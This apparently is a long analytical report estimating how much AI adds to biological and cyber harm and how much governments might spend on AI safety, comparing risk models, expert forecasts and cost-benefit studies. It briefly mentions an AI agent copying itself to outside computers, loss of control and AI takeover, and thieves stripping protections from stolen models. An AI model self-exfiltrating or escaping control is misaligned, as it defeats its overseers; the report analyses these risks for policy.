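| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
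|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the pathogen ($L$) | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would not be stopped ($O$) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million per year ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12%, then 0.24% | 0.03%, then 0.69% | 0.01%, then 0.21% |

The groups' chances add up to 0.16 percent a year without the AI system and 1.14 percent with it. Righetti's computer simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives 0.15 and 1.05 percent. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, which puts the loss from the extra 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year.

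The 10-point rise among science graduates, which gets most of the attention, would by itself bring the total only to about 0.5 percent. Righetti also assumes that AI would help the other two groups, and that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try once success became more likely. Without that doubling, the total would be about 0.7 percent, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motives. The help with planning adds little or nothing to the result, because Righetti assumes that the extra people who got that far would be less able than those who can do it today.

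In the simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 percent. They stay below 33,000 if only the graduates' willingness rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Willingness is also the input with the least evidence. The estimated rate was about 0.01 per million science graduates a year based on past cases, and 0.1 based on a comparison with plots against US presidents. Righetti settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records probably miss many people who gave up or whom the police stopped early. For one toxin, there have been about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some experts told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

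### Deaths per epidemic

Dividing the headline toll of 14,000 deaths by the 1.05 percent probability of an epidemic gives 1.3 million deaths per epidemic, about half of the 2.5 million that Righetti put into the model. The figures differ because the headline death tolls are medians of the simulations. Multiplying 2.5 million by the 0.9 percentage point increase in probability gives 22,500 extra deaths a year, valued at almost $200 billion, instead of 12,000.

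Even that may be too low, because expected harm is an average, and a fat tail raises the average well above the median. Righetti's 90 percent range for the AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, as is common when many uncertain quantities are multiplied, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000 deaths a year.

The estimated size of an epidemic depends just as much on the tail. Most of the averages that Righetti derives from historical data and surveys are between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Natural epidemics, including Covid-19, are the only guide to the death toll of a deliberate one, which might be milder or worse.

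Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower than the model's, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. They had first read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which probably drew their answers towards the same figures. Some gave ranges that did not overlap.

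The model leaves out governments and larger groups, so it probably understates the total biological risk from AI this capable. In a scenario where technology also makes the pathogens more dangerous, expected deaths reach 52,000 a year.

### What a larger panel expected

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) studied more broadly how large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, affect the risk of an epidemic. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

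The forecasters expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a pathogen like the one in Righetti's model, the median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI, if developers kept their models closed and hard to trick into giving dangerous help and the law required laboratory suppliers to screen customers and orders. This is encouraging, but it is an opinion that depends on the safeguards working as described and on nobody being able to download the most capable models and strip out their protections.

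Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers would put the current risk at 1.5 percent. But when the institute later surveyed a different panel on nearly the same question, the median was 0.3 percent again. The second panel may not have heard about the test, but it seems more likely that the actual result affected people's estimates less than the hypothetical one had.

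### The trial with 153 novices

A high score on a written test does not show that AI can teach someone to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices do such work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks representing skills a biological attacker would need. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

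Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not produce the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, although the tasks and participants differed from those in the scenario.

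The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. Combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

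Newer models could help more. The AI models in the trial often made mistakes on one of the core tasks, and participants had too little background to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn hands-on skills better by watching. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and more experienced users may benefit more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But some things were easier for participants than they would be for an attacker, because the trial provided a working laboratory and participants didn't have to hide what they were doing.

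Other experiments suggest that how much AI helps depends heavily on the kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. The paper also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The novice trial did not measure how much AI helps such people.

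Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median prediction was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 percent. Experts had earlier underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult written test, but here they overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. These errors are a good reason to be careful with the 1.5 percent.

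After learning the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. If 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group finished in a future trial, a fivefold improvement, they would roughly double their estimate. Their definition of an outbreak includes accidents, which novices with AI might not affect much, and they evidently think a novice would need more than skill to cause an epidemic.

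### Why there is still no numerical threshold

Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm AI adds to cybercrime, but found too little evidence to set a numerical threshold for biology. They could check the number of cyberattacks, the success rate and the harm per success against at least some observations, but had no useful observations of any of the three for biology. Experts can provide numbers for biology, but nobody can test those numbers because the attacks have not happened.

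An attack's success rate is hard to estimate because the attack requires both knowledge and physical work. Suppose an attack has two stages that depend on knowledge, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and one that depends on practical skill, with a 1 percent chance. The overall chance is 0.25 percent. An AI model that made both knowledge stages certain to succeed would quadruple the overall chance to 1 percent, the limit set by the practical stage. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage, in which case a single low figure for that stage overstates the attack's difficulty. They also expect better laboratory automation to weaken the physical barriers.

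Most tests measure the knowledge stages, where AI does very well. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a whole attack, still distinguishes between the best models and has been checked by more than one company. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Experts scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and have no published margins of error, so the differences between the models may be due to chance.

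Anterola and colleagues would like to use a threshold that would apply if AI at least doubled an attacker's chance of success in a cautious reading of the simulations, with the gain concentrated in the physical stages. The expert estimates needed to calculate this do not exist yet.

This is consistent with Righetti's damage estimate, which assumes that AI has already passed a specified test of practical skill. Even the low end of that scenario, 1,200 deaths a year, amounts to $12 billion a year at $10 million a life, well above the $1 billion benchmark that Anterola and colleagues use for cyber. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident that an AI system with that skill would be dangerous, but cannot reliably tell from existing test scores whether a model has it. AI companies that add safeguards as a precaution are responding to the same problem.

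### The sceptics' case

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that the claim that AI increases biological risk needs both a sound account of how it would do so and a robust test of that account. Righetti offers an account. The novice trial is one of the few tests of any part of it, and its results so far are closer to what sceptics expected.

Their other main argument is that attacks are rare. The United States alone trains almost 10,000 people a year to PhD level in the biological sciences, as Transformer points out, yet hardly any of them have attacked anyone. If skill were the only thing missing, attacks should have increased as the number of experts grew. Batalis notes that people with the skills may not want to use them, but says attacks have been so few that it is hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else prevents them.

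Righetti's model already accounts for this. Its baseline is about one release by a lone attacker per century, and a fifth of releases become epidemics, so it predicts a record with no such epidemic. If the annual chance of an epidemic were 0.15 percent, the chance of none in 50 years would be 93 percent. It would be 61 percent at an annual chance of 1 percent, and only 0.5 percent at 10 percent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a very high risk before AI, but it is little help in distinguishing between Righetti's two scenarios. If willing attackers are ten times rarer than Righetti estimates, the result falls to a tenth, or 1,200 extra deaths a year.

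The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, finds little support for Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. A long report for the US government on risky research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists on biological weapons, but in one expert's view never produced one that would have changed the outcome of a battle. A reader replied that biology may be far more advanced by 2085, and that there can be no direct evidence yet about what amateurs will be able to do then. That is true, but it doesn't make the 1 in 30 estimate any easier to justify.

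Thorstad's argument is a good reason not to rank biology by its potential to cause extinction. It is much weaker against Righetti's estimate, because 80 million deaths is 32 times the toll of Righetti's average epidemic.

The difficulty of laboratory work is good evidence against an imminent wave of attacks by novices, but it is less reassuring about trained people. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated attackers, and in Righetti's model, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. Trained people already have many of the practical skills that novices lack, so AI's help with the remaining problems might be more useful to them.

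### Biology and cyber compared

The table puts both sets of estimates in dollars, at $10 million a life.

| | Cyber | Biological, lone attackers only |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline per year | $500 billion | $20 billion (2,000 deaths) |
| 90 percent range for the baseline | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $1.5 billion to $350 billion |
| Added by AI per year | $68 billion | $120 billion (12,000 deaths) |
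| Condition for that increase | The public can use a model like Mythos Preview | AI passes Righetti's two tests |
| Harm from one very damaging event | $10 billion to $150 billion for a worm | $25 trillion (2.5 million deaths) |

The estimates of the cyber and biological harm that AI adds differ by less than a factor of two, which is far too little to rank one above the other. They also describe different situations, since the cyber figure is for public access to an existing model and the biological figure is for practical help that nobody has yet demonstrated. Most of the added cyber harm comes from common crimes that happen every year, while the added biological harm comes from an extra chance of about 1 in 110 each year that a great many people die.

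Biology clearly ranks first in expected harm if the comparison uses the average of Righetti's simulations instead of the median. If the average is four times the median, AI adds about $500 billion a year in expected biological damage, and biology's lead comes entirely from the rare simulations with very high damage. Someone who distrusts those simulations has no strong reason to rank biology first by expected harm, though it would still rank first by the harm from a single event.

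The top of the range for the biological baseline is about 240 times the bottom, compared with 10 times for the cyber baseline. More laboratory trials would help show whether AI has passed Righetti's first test, but they would not narrow the biological range much. Righetti attributes most of its width to uncertainty about how many biology PhDs would want to cause an epidemic and how bad the worst epidemics could be, and laboratory trials cannot measure either. Intelligence agencies may know more about the number of such PhDs from plots that never became public.

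## Whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies heavy spending

A government can decide whether to buy a safeguard without knowing exactly how many people want to start an epidemic, as long as it can judge whether the safeguard would avert more harm than it costs. If each life is valued at $10 million, even a small cut in the chance of a disaster that kills millions is worth a lot of money. Regulators use this method, cost-benefit analysis, for road safety and air pollution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied it to the chance that AI kills everyone and concluded that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is usually worthwhile. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than $310 billion for the United States.

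Jones makes a simple argument and then builds a model to support it. The simple argument holds up better than the model.

### From Covid-19 to a price for AI risk

Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, and Jones puts its mortality rate at around 0.3 percent. The country lost nearly 4 percent of its GDP as people stayed home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade or two, though others put it far lower. If the higher estimates are right, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

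Jones doesn't want to rely on the comparison, and says there is little sense that 4 percent was the best amount to give up. Another difficulty is that the 0.3 percent describes deaths that happened despite the precautions, while the benefit of the precautions was preventing further deaths. If the precautions lowered the average person's risk by 0.1 percentage points, society paid 4 percent of GDP for that reduction alone.

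If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the US GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over two decades, that is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person. This is the most people should pay to remove the entire risk. Spending that removed only a tenth of it would be worth at most $500 a year to each person.

None of this depends on the welfare of future generations, so people who reject Bostrom's argument about $10^{16}$ future lives can still accept it.

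### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person with income $y$ spends $x$ on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, $c$. After a period of $T$ years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses $x$ to maximize

$$u(c) + (1 - \delta(x))\,\beta V \quad \text{where } c + x = y$$

Here $u(c)$ is the satisfaction from consuming now, $\delta(x)$ is the chance of extinction after spending $x$, $V$ is the value of the life that remains if people survive, and $\beta$ discounts it because it comes later. The best level of spending satisfies

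$$u'(c) = -\delta'(x)\,\beta V$$

The left side is what the last dollar spent would have been worth as consumption, and the right side is the expected future life it saves. If the right side is larger, the person should spend more.

To find the best amount, Jones needs to know how quickly spending lowers the risk. He assumes

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\, e^{-\alpha x}$$

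where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money can remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the money is. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and a second would lower it to 0.625 percent. People have ten years before the risk arrives. Each row below changes one assumption.

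| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Five years until the risk arrives | 16.9% | 0.78% |
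| Twenty years until the risk arrives | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best amount to spend, as in the sixth row, because it takes less money to remove most of the risk that can be removed. A longer horizon lowers the annual share because people can spread the cost over more years.

The best spending can also be zero. If $\xi$ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and $W$ is the value of removing all of it, measured in years of GDP, Jones finds that spending is worthwhile only if approximately

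$$\xi \times T \times W > 1$$

In the baseline, $W$ is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If money were a fifth as effective, or could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product would be 0.6 and the best spending would be zero. The best spending would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0 to 2 percent and varying the other inputs. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP.

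### Checking the baseline

In the baseline result, people spend about four times what the reduction in risk is worth. Spending 15.8 percent of $85,000 comes to about $13,400 per person a year, or $134,000 over ten years. That lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cost is about $40 million for each death averted, and it is above $20 million in every row of the table.

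The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation includes only one year of lost consumption but the protection from ten years of spending. Eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP in total, yet the spending level that comes out of the model is almost 1.6 years of GDP to remove two-thirds of it.

Correcting this removes $T$ from the condition. The baseline product then falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best level of spending is zero, because even the first dollar averts only about 40 cents' worth of deaths. With a ten-year horizon, the table's 15.8 percent would be the right level of spending for an initial risk of 10 percent rather than 1 percent, and its 8.3 percent would be right for a risk of 5 percent. Most of the simulations with risks of up to 2 percent would give zero spending.

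This weakens the simple calculation much less, since that calculation spreads the $100,000 over the years correctly. It also doesn't rule out a more modest programme. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years, that would cost $1 trillion. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are valued at $3,400 trillion, so the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. If the risk is 1 percent, the programme would have to remove about 3 percent of it.

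Under the baseline assumptions, $1 trillion lowers the risk by 0.011 percentage points, about a third of what is needed to justify the spending. But those assumptions are about what a whole year's GDP would achieve, and the first trillion might achieve much more per dollar, since people would presumably start with the best projects. The case for spending $100 billion a year depends almost entirely on whether early spending is that much more effective.

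### Using a value drawn from small risks

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* gives 1 in 10,000 as a common size for the risks economists use to estimate the value of a life. A 1 percent risk is 100 times larger. At $10 million a life, a 20 percent risk of death would call for spending $2 million per person to eliminate it, which is more than many people earn in a lifetime.

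The model partly allows for this, since each dollar people give up hurts more as their consumption falls. The problem is modest for a 1 percent risk. If people would pay only half of the $100,000, the value of a life would fall from $10 million to $5 million, and the break-even point for the $100 billion programme would rise from 0.03 to 0.06 percentage points. For a 20 percent risk, the $10 million figure is hardly usable.

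The figure may also be too low. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Someone facing a 1 percent personal risk of death can expect family, friends and country to survive them. If people would pay extra to protect those, adding up the value of individual lives understates the value of humanity's survival. Lashkari also mentions catastrophes that don't end in death, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power, which the value of a life doesn't cover.

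### What the money would achieve

Shulman and Thornley make a broader argument that is easier to check. They consider any catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people, whether the cause is nuclear war, a pandemic or AI, and list measures the US government could fund to reduce the risk. These include vaccine prototypes, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. Funding all the measures for a decade would cost less than $400 billion.

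They assume the measures lower the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. The measures therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to people already alive.

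These are cautious choices. With a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, a value of $11.8 million per statistical life and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But under the cautious assumptions, the measures aren't worthwhile if they reduce the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the evidence and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This thought experiment makes the figure sound plausible but doesn't measure the actual reduction.

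On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, $1 trillion would reduce risk by 0.25 percentage points if later spending were as effective as the first $400 billion. In Jones's baseline, it reduces risk by 0.011 points, less than a twentieth as much. Shulman and Thornley cover more dangers than Jones does, which explains some of the gap. The rest is a disagreement about how well the money works. Uncertainty about effectiveness matters as much here as uncertainty about the risk itself, but it gets much less attention.

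A third calculation, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), assumes that the spending would make success certain. It finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even if the probability of one is about 1 percent, at the bottom of the range of expert estimates. Because this figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, it doesn't justify spending 10 percent on research that might fail.

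Even effective measures overlap, so each removes less risk when others are already in place. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points, but whichever came second would remove only 0.25. Adding the separate estimates would give a reduction of 1 percentage point, the entire risk, when a quarter of it would remain.

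They use this to argue that spending beyond what cost-benefit analysis supports would reduce existential risk by only a little more. It also means that a good average return is weak evidence that the last few billion dollars are well spent. For example, a $400 billion package with benefits of $646 billion could include $100 billion of measures that achieve almost nothing.

### When safety delays the benefits of AI

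The analysis so far has counted only the money spent as the cost of mitigation. But Lashkari points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from slowing AI down, which would slow economic growth and delay medical advances. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept for those benefits.

He starts with an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. For each year of life at stake, using the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss of 0.06 years of consumption (1 percent of 6) and a gain of 0.10, so it is worth continuing. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the loss would be 0.12, which exceeds the gain, and the AI would not be worth using at all.

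As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. They should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss from extinction then equals the gain from further growth. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 1-in-3 chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If $\gamma$ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

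A second version treats the risk as a single gamble at the start. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for 10 percent growth.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value ($\gamma$) | AI raises growth only | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The values in the right-hand column are much higher because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumer goods do. Someone who would otherwise die of cancer may reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI.

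Economists disagree about which row to use. Jones favours the lower ones, partly because a value of 1 or less would justify accepting almost any risk in exchange for unlimited consumption. But Lashkari notes that studies of how the value of life rises with income suggest values between about 0.3 and 0.8, which would make people more willing to gamble than the top row implies. Growiec and Prettner are more cautious. With a value of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, they would develop the technology only if the risk were below 0.28 percent.

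The same trade-off applies to a pause in AI development. In Jones's hopeful case, AI cuts the annual death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. A one-year pause would then raise each person's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points, exactly as much as it would lower that chance by halving a 1 percent risk of extinction. Counting years of life instead of deaths favours the pause, since most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If an ordinary death takes away 10 years of life on average and extinction would take away 40 per person, the pause saves four times as many years as it loses. The case for a pause is also stronger if the medical benefits would take decades to arrive anyway.

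*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an extension for effective altruists of the original paper, assumes that the economy would grow 2 percent a year without AI. This makes the gamble on AI less attractive, and in one case cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15. The extension also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good. It helps if the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer and either the risk drops to 0.9 percent or people care a lot about the future. The gain can then reach 3.27 percent of the value of the future, while the losses in the other cases are about 0.4 percent. A correction from August 2025 notes errors in a further calculation of the best pause length.

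Companies may be able to reduce risk without delaying new AI abilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that uses 50 percent of its computing power to improve its models, 45 percent to serve customers and 5 percent for safety research. If the developer does more safety research by taking computing power from serving customers, new abilities arrive on the same dates. In one scenario, giving up 11.5 percent of customer services during an 18-month period of rapid progress lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. In another, the chance falls from 75 to 51 percent.

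These reductions are far larger than those in the other models, and they follow from assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. Gan presents them as conditional scenarios, not forecasts. More narrowly, the model shows that the loss from diverting computing power to safety depends on whether it comes from customers or from research. Taking it from customers deprives them of services now, while taking it from research delays the benefits of the finished technology. The loss is smaller with research if customers would gain little from having the technology finished sooner.

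### Harm averted per dollar

Each dollar should go where it averts the most harm, which may not be the category with the greatest potential damage. Suppose that loss of control has an expected harm of $100 billion a year and cyberattacks $20 billion. The first $1 billion spent on loss of control would prevent 2 percent of the harm, or $2 billion. The first $1 billion spent on cyber defence would prevent 25 percent, or $5 billion, and the second another 5 percent, or $1 billion. The first $1 billion should therefore go to cyber defence and the next to loss of control. How much harm the next dollar averts also depends on how tractable the problem is and how much others have already spent on it.

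The budget that Shulman and Thornley propose does not allocate money in proportion to risk. They use Ord's estimates of 10 percent for the risk from AI over a century and 3 percent for engineered pandemics. Yet of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, about $300 billion goes to pandemics and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance, because measures such as nationwide wastewater sampling cost more than the AI research in their plan.

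The case for the pandemic measures is also the strongest, because it doesn't depend on AI or on any unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. If the measures lowered the annual chance of one from 1 to 0.8 percent, they would save $32 billion a year on average, slightly more than they cost.

The table compares this with AI research. The AI column uses the cautious value of $646 billion for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, and an assumed, purely illustrative reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe over the decade. That reduction is about 1 percent of the ten-year risk implied by Ord's estimate.

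| | Pandemic measures | AI safety and governance |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $30 billion | $1 billion |
| Harm averted per year | $32 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Harm averted per dollar | $1.07 | $6.50 |
| Per dollar, if the measures work a tenth as well | $0.11 | $0.65 |

The estimated return per dollar on AI research is six times that of the pandemic measures, but this assumes that the research would remove a hundredth of the risk, an effect nobody has measured. If it removed only a thousandth, it would rank below the pandemic measures. The figures in the pandemic column are also too low because they leave out pandemics worse than Covid-19. Even a high return on the first $1 billion a year would not justify moving the other $30 billion into AI research, because the thirtieth billion would probably achieve far less than the first.

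Some safeguards reduce several kinds of harm. Better security at AI companies, for example, makes it harder for thieves to steal a model and remove its protections, whether they want it for biological weapons or for hacking. It could also make it harder for an AI agent to copy itself to outside computers. Suppose this security costs $2 billion a year and each year averts $1.2 billion in harm from cyberattacks, $900 million from biological weapons and $500 million from loss of control. The total benefit is $2.6 billion, so the security is worth buying. But if three agencies each counted only one of these harms, all three would reject it, because no single benefit exceeds the cost.

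The case for shared safeguards also depends less on how the risks are ranked. If the estimate for loss of control fell to zero, the benefits would still be $2.1 billion. But counting the same protection twice overstates the benefits. If other measures have already halved the risk from stolen models, better security can avert only about half as much damage.

### How much people spend now

No one publishes a complete total for AI safety spending, and the best current figures cover only philanthropy. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, lists about $550 million in 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 figure and $1 billion of the 2026 figure. Many of the amounts are estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

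The totals have risen fast since Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, but $1.8 billion is still about 0.006 percent of US GDP. Jones considers $100 billion a year easy to justify, which is more than 50 times as much. One percent of GDP would be more than all US private investment in AI in 2025, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts at $285.9 billion.

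The philanthropic figures leave out spending by governments and by the AI companies themselves. The companies may well spend more than the philanthropists, since 1 percent of that private investment would be $2.9 billion. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence. Gan also cites a 2024 proposal by Bengio and others that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety and ethical use, but neither shows what anyone spent. Still, the uncounted spending would have to be very large to bring the total near $100 billion.

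Companies have a reason to spend too little on safety, because most of the people a catastrophe would kill are neither their customers nor their shareholders. According to Gilson, Jones compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company expects the others to continue whether or not it slows down. He suggests taxing the specialised chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

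It is much less clear that the field could use $100 billion a year well. Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, and distributing $100 billion at that size would take about 56,000 grants a year. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, $100 billion would pay for 100,000 of them, but the field cannot quickly train that many experienced people. The money may become available anyway. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that new philanthropic fortunes could support $37 billion to $100 billion of giving a year across all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use.

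Physical protection can absorb more spending. Vaccine factories, stocks of protective equipment, wastewater monitoring and the repair of old hospital software all cost billions, and the firms that supply them already exist. Spending on this scale would therefore resemble a public works programme, aimed mostly at pandemics and cyberattacks, more than a vast expansion of AI research. It would do little to stop an AI system that was more capable than the people defending against it.

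## How to decide when the probabilities are themselves in doubt

Vaccine factories and repairs to hospital software can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because people know roughly how often pandemics and cyberattacks happen. Nobody knows even roughly how likely an AI takeover is, and the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave probabilities from far below 1 percent to more than 75 percent. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing under such deep uncertainty. Many favour heavy mitigation, but only on premises that a sceptic could reject.

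A hypothetical decision makes the rules easier to compare. Heavy mitigation costs $1 trillion over a decade, equal to Jones's $100 billion a year, and halves whatever harm AI does. Light mitigation costs and prevents almost nothing. Severe harm is 10 million deaths, or $100 trillion at $10 million a life, and moderate harm is $1 trillion. The table gives the total loss, including the cost of mitigation.

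| | Severe harm | Moderate harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light mitigation | $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $0 |
| Heavy mitigation | $51 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $1 trillion |

Heavy mitigation saves $49 trillion if the harm is severe and wastes at most $1 trillion otherwise, so it has the lower expected loss if the chance of severe harm is above 1 to 2 percent, depending on how likely moderate harm is. A rough idea of the probability may be enough. Someone who is sure only that the chance is between 3 and 30 percent should choose heavy mitigation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) and thinks most hard regulatory problems involve it. But if the range runs from 0.01 to 20 percent, comparing expected losses does not show which option is better.

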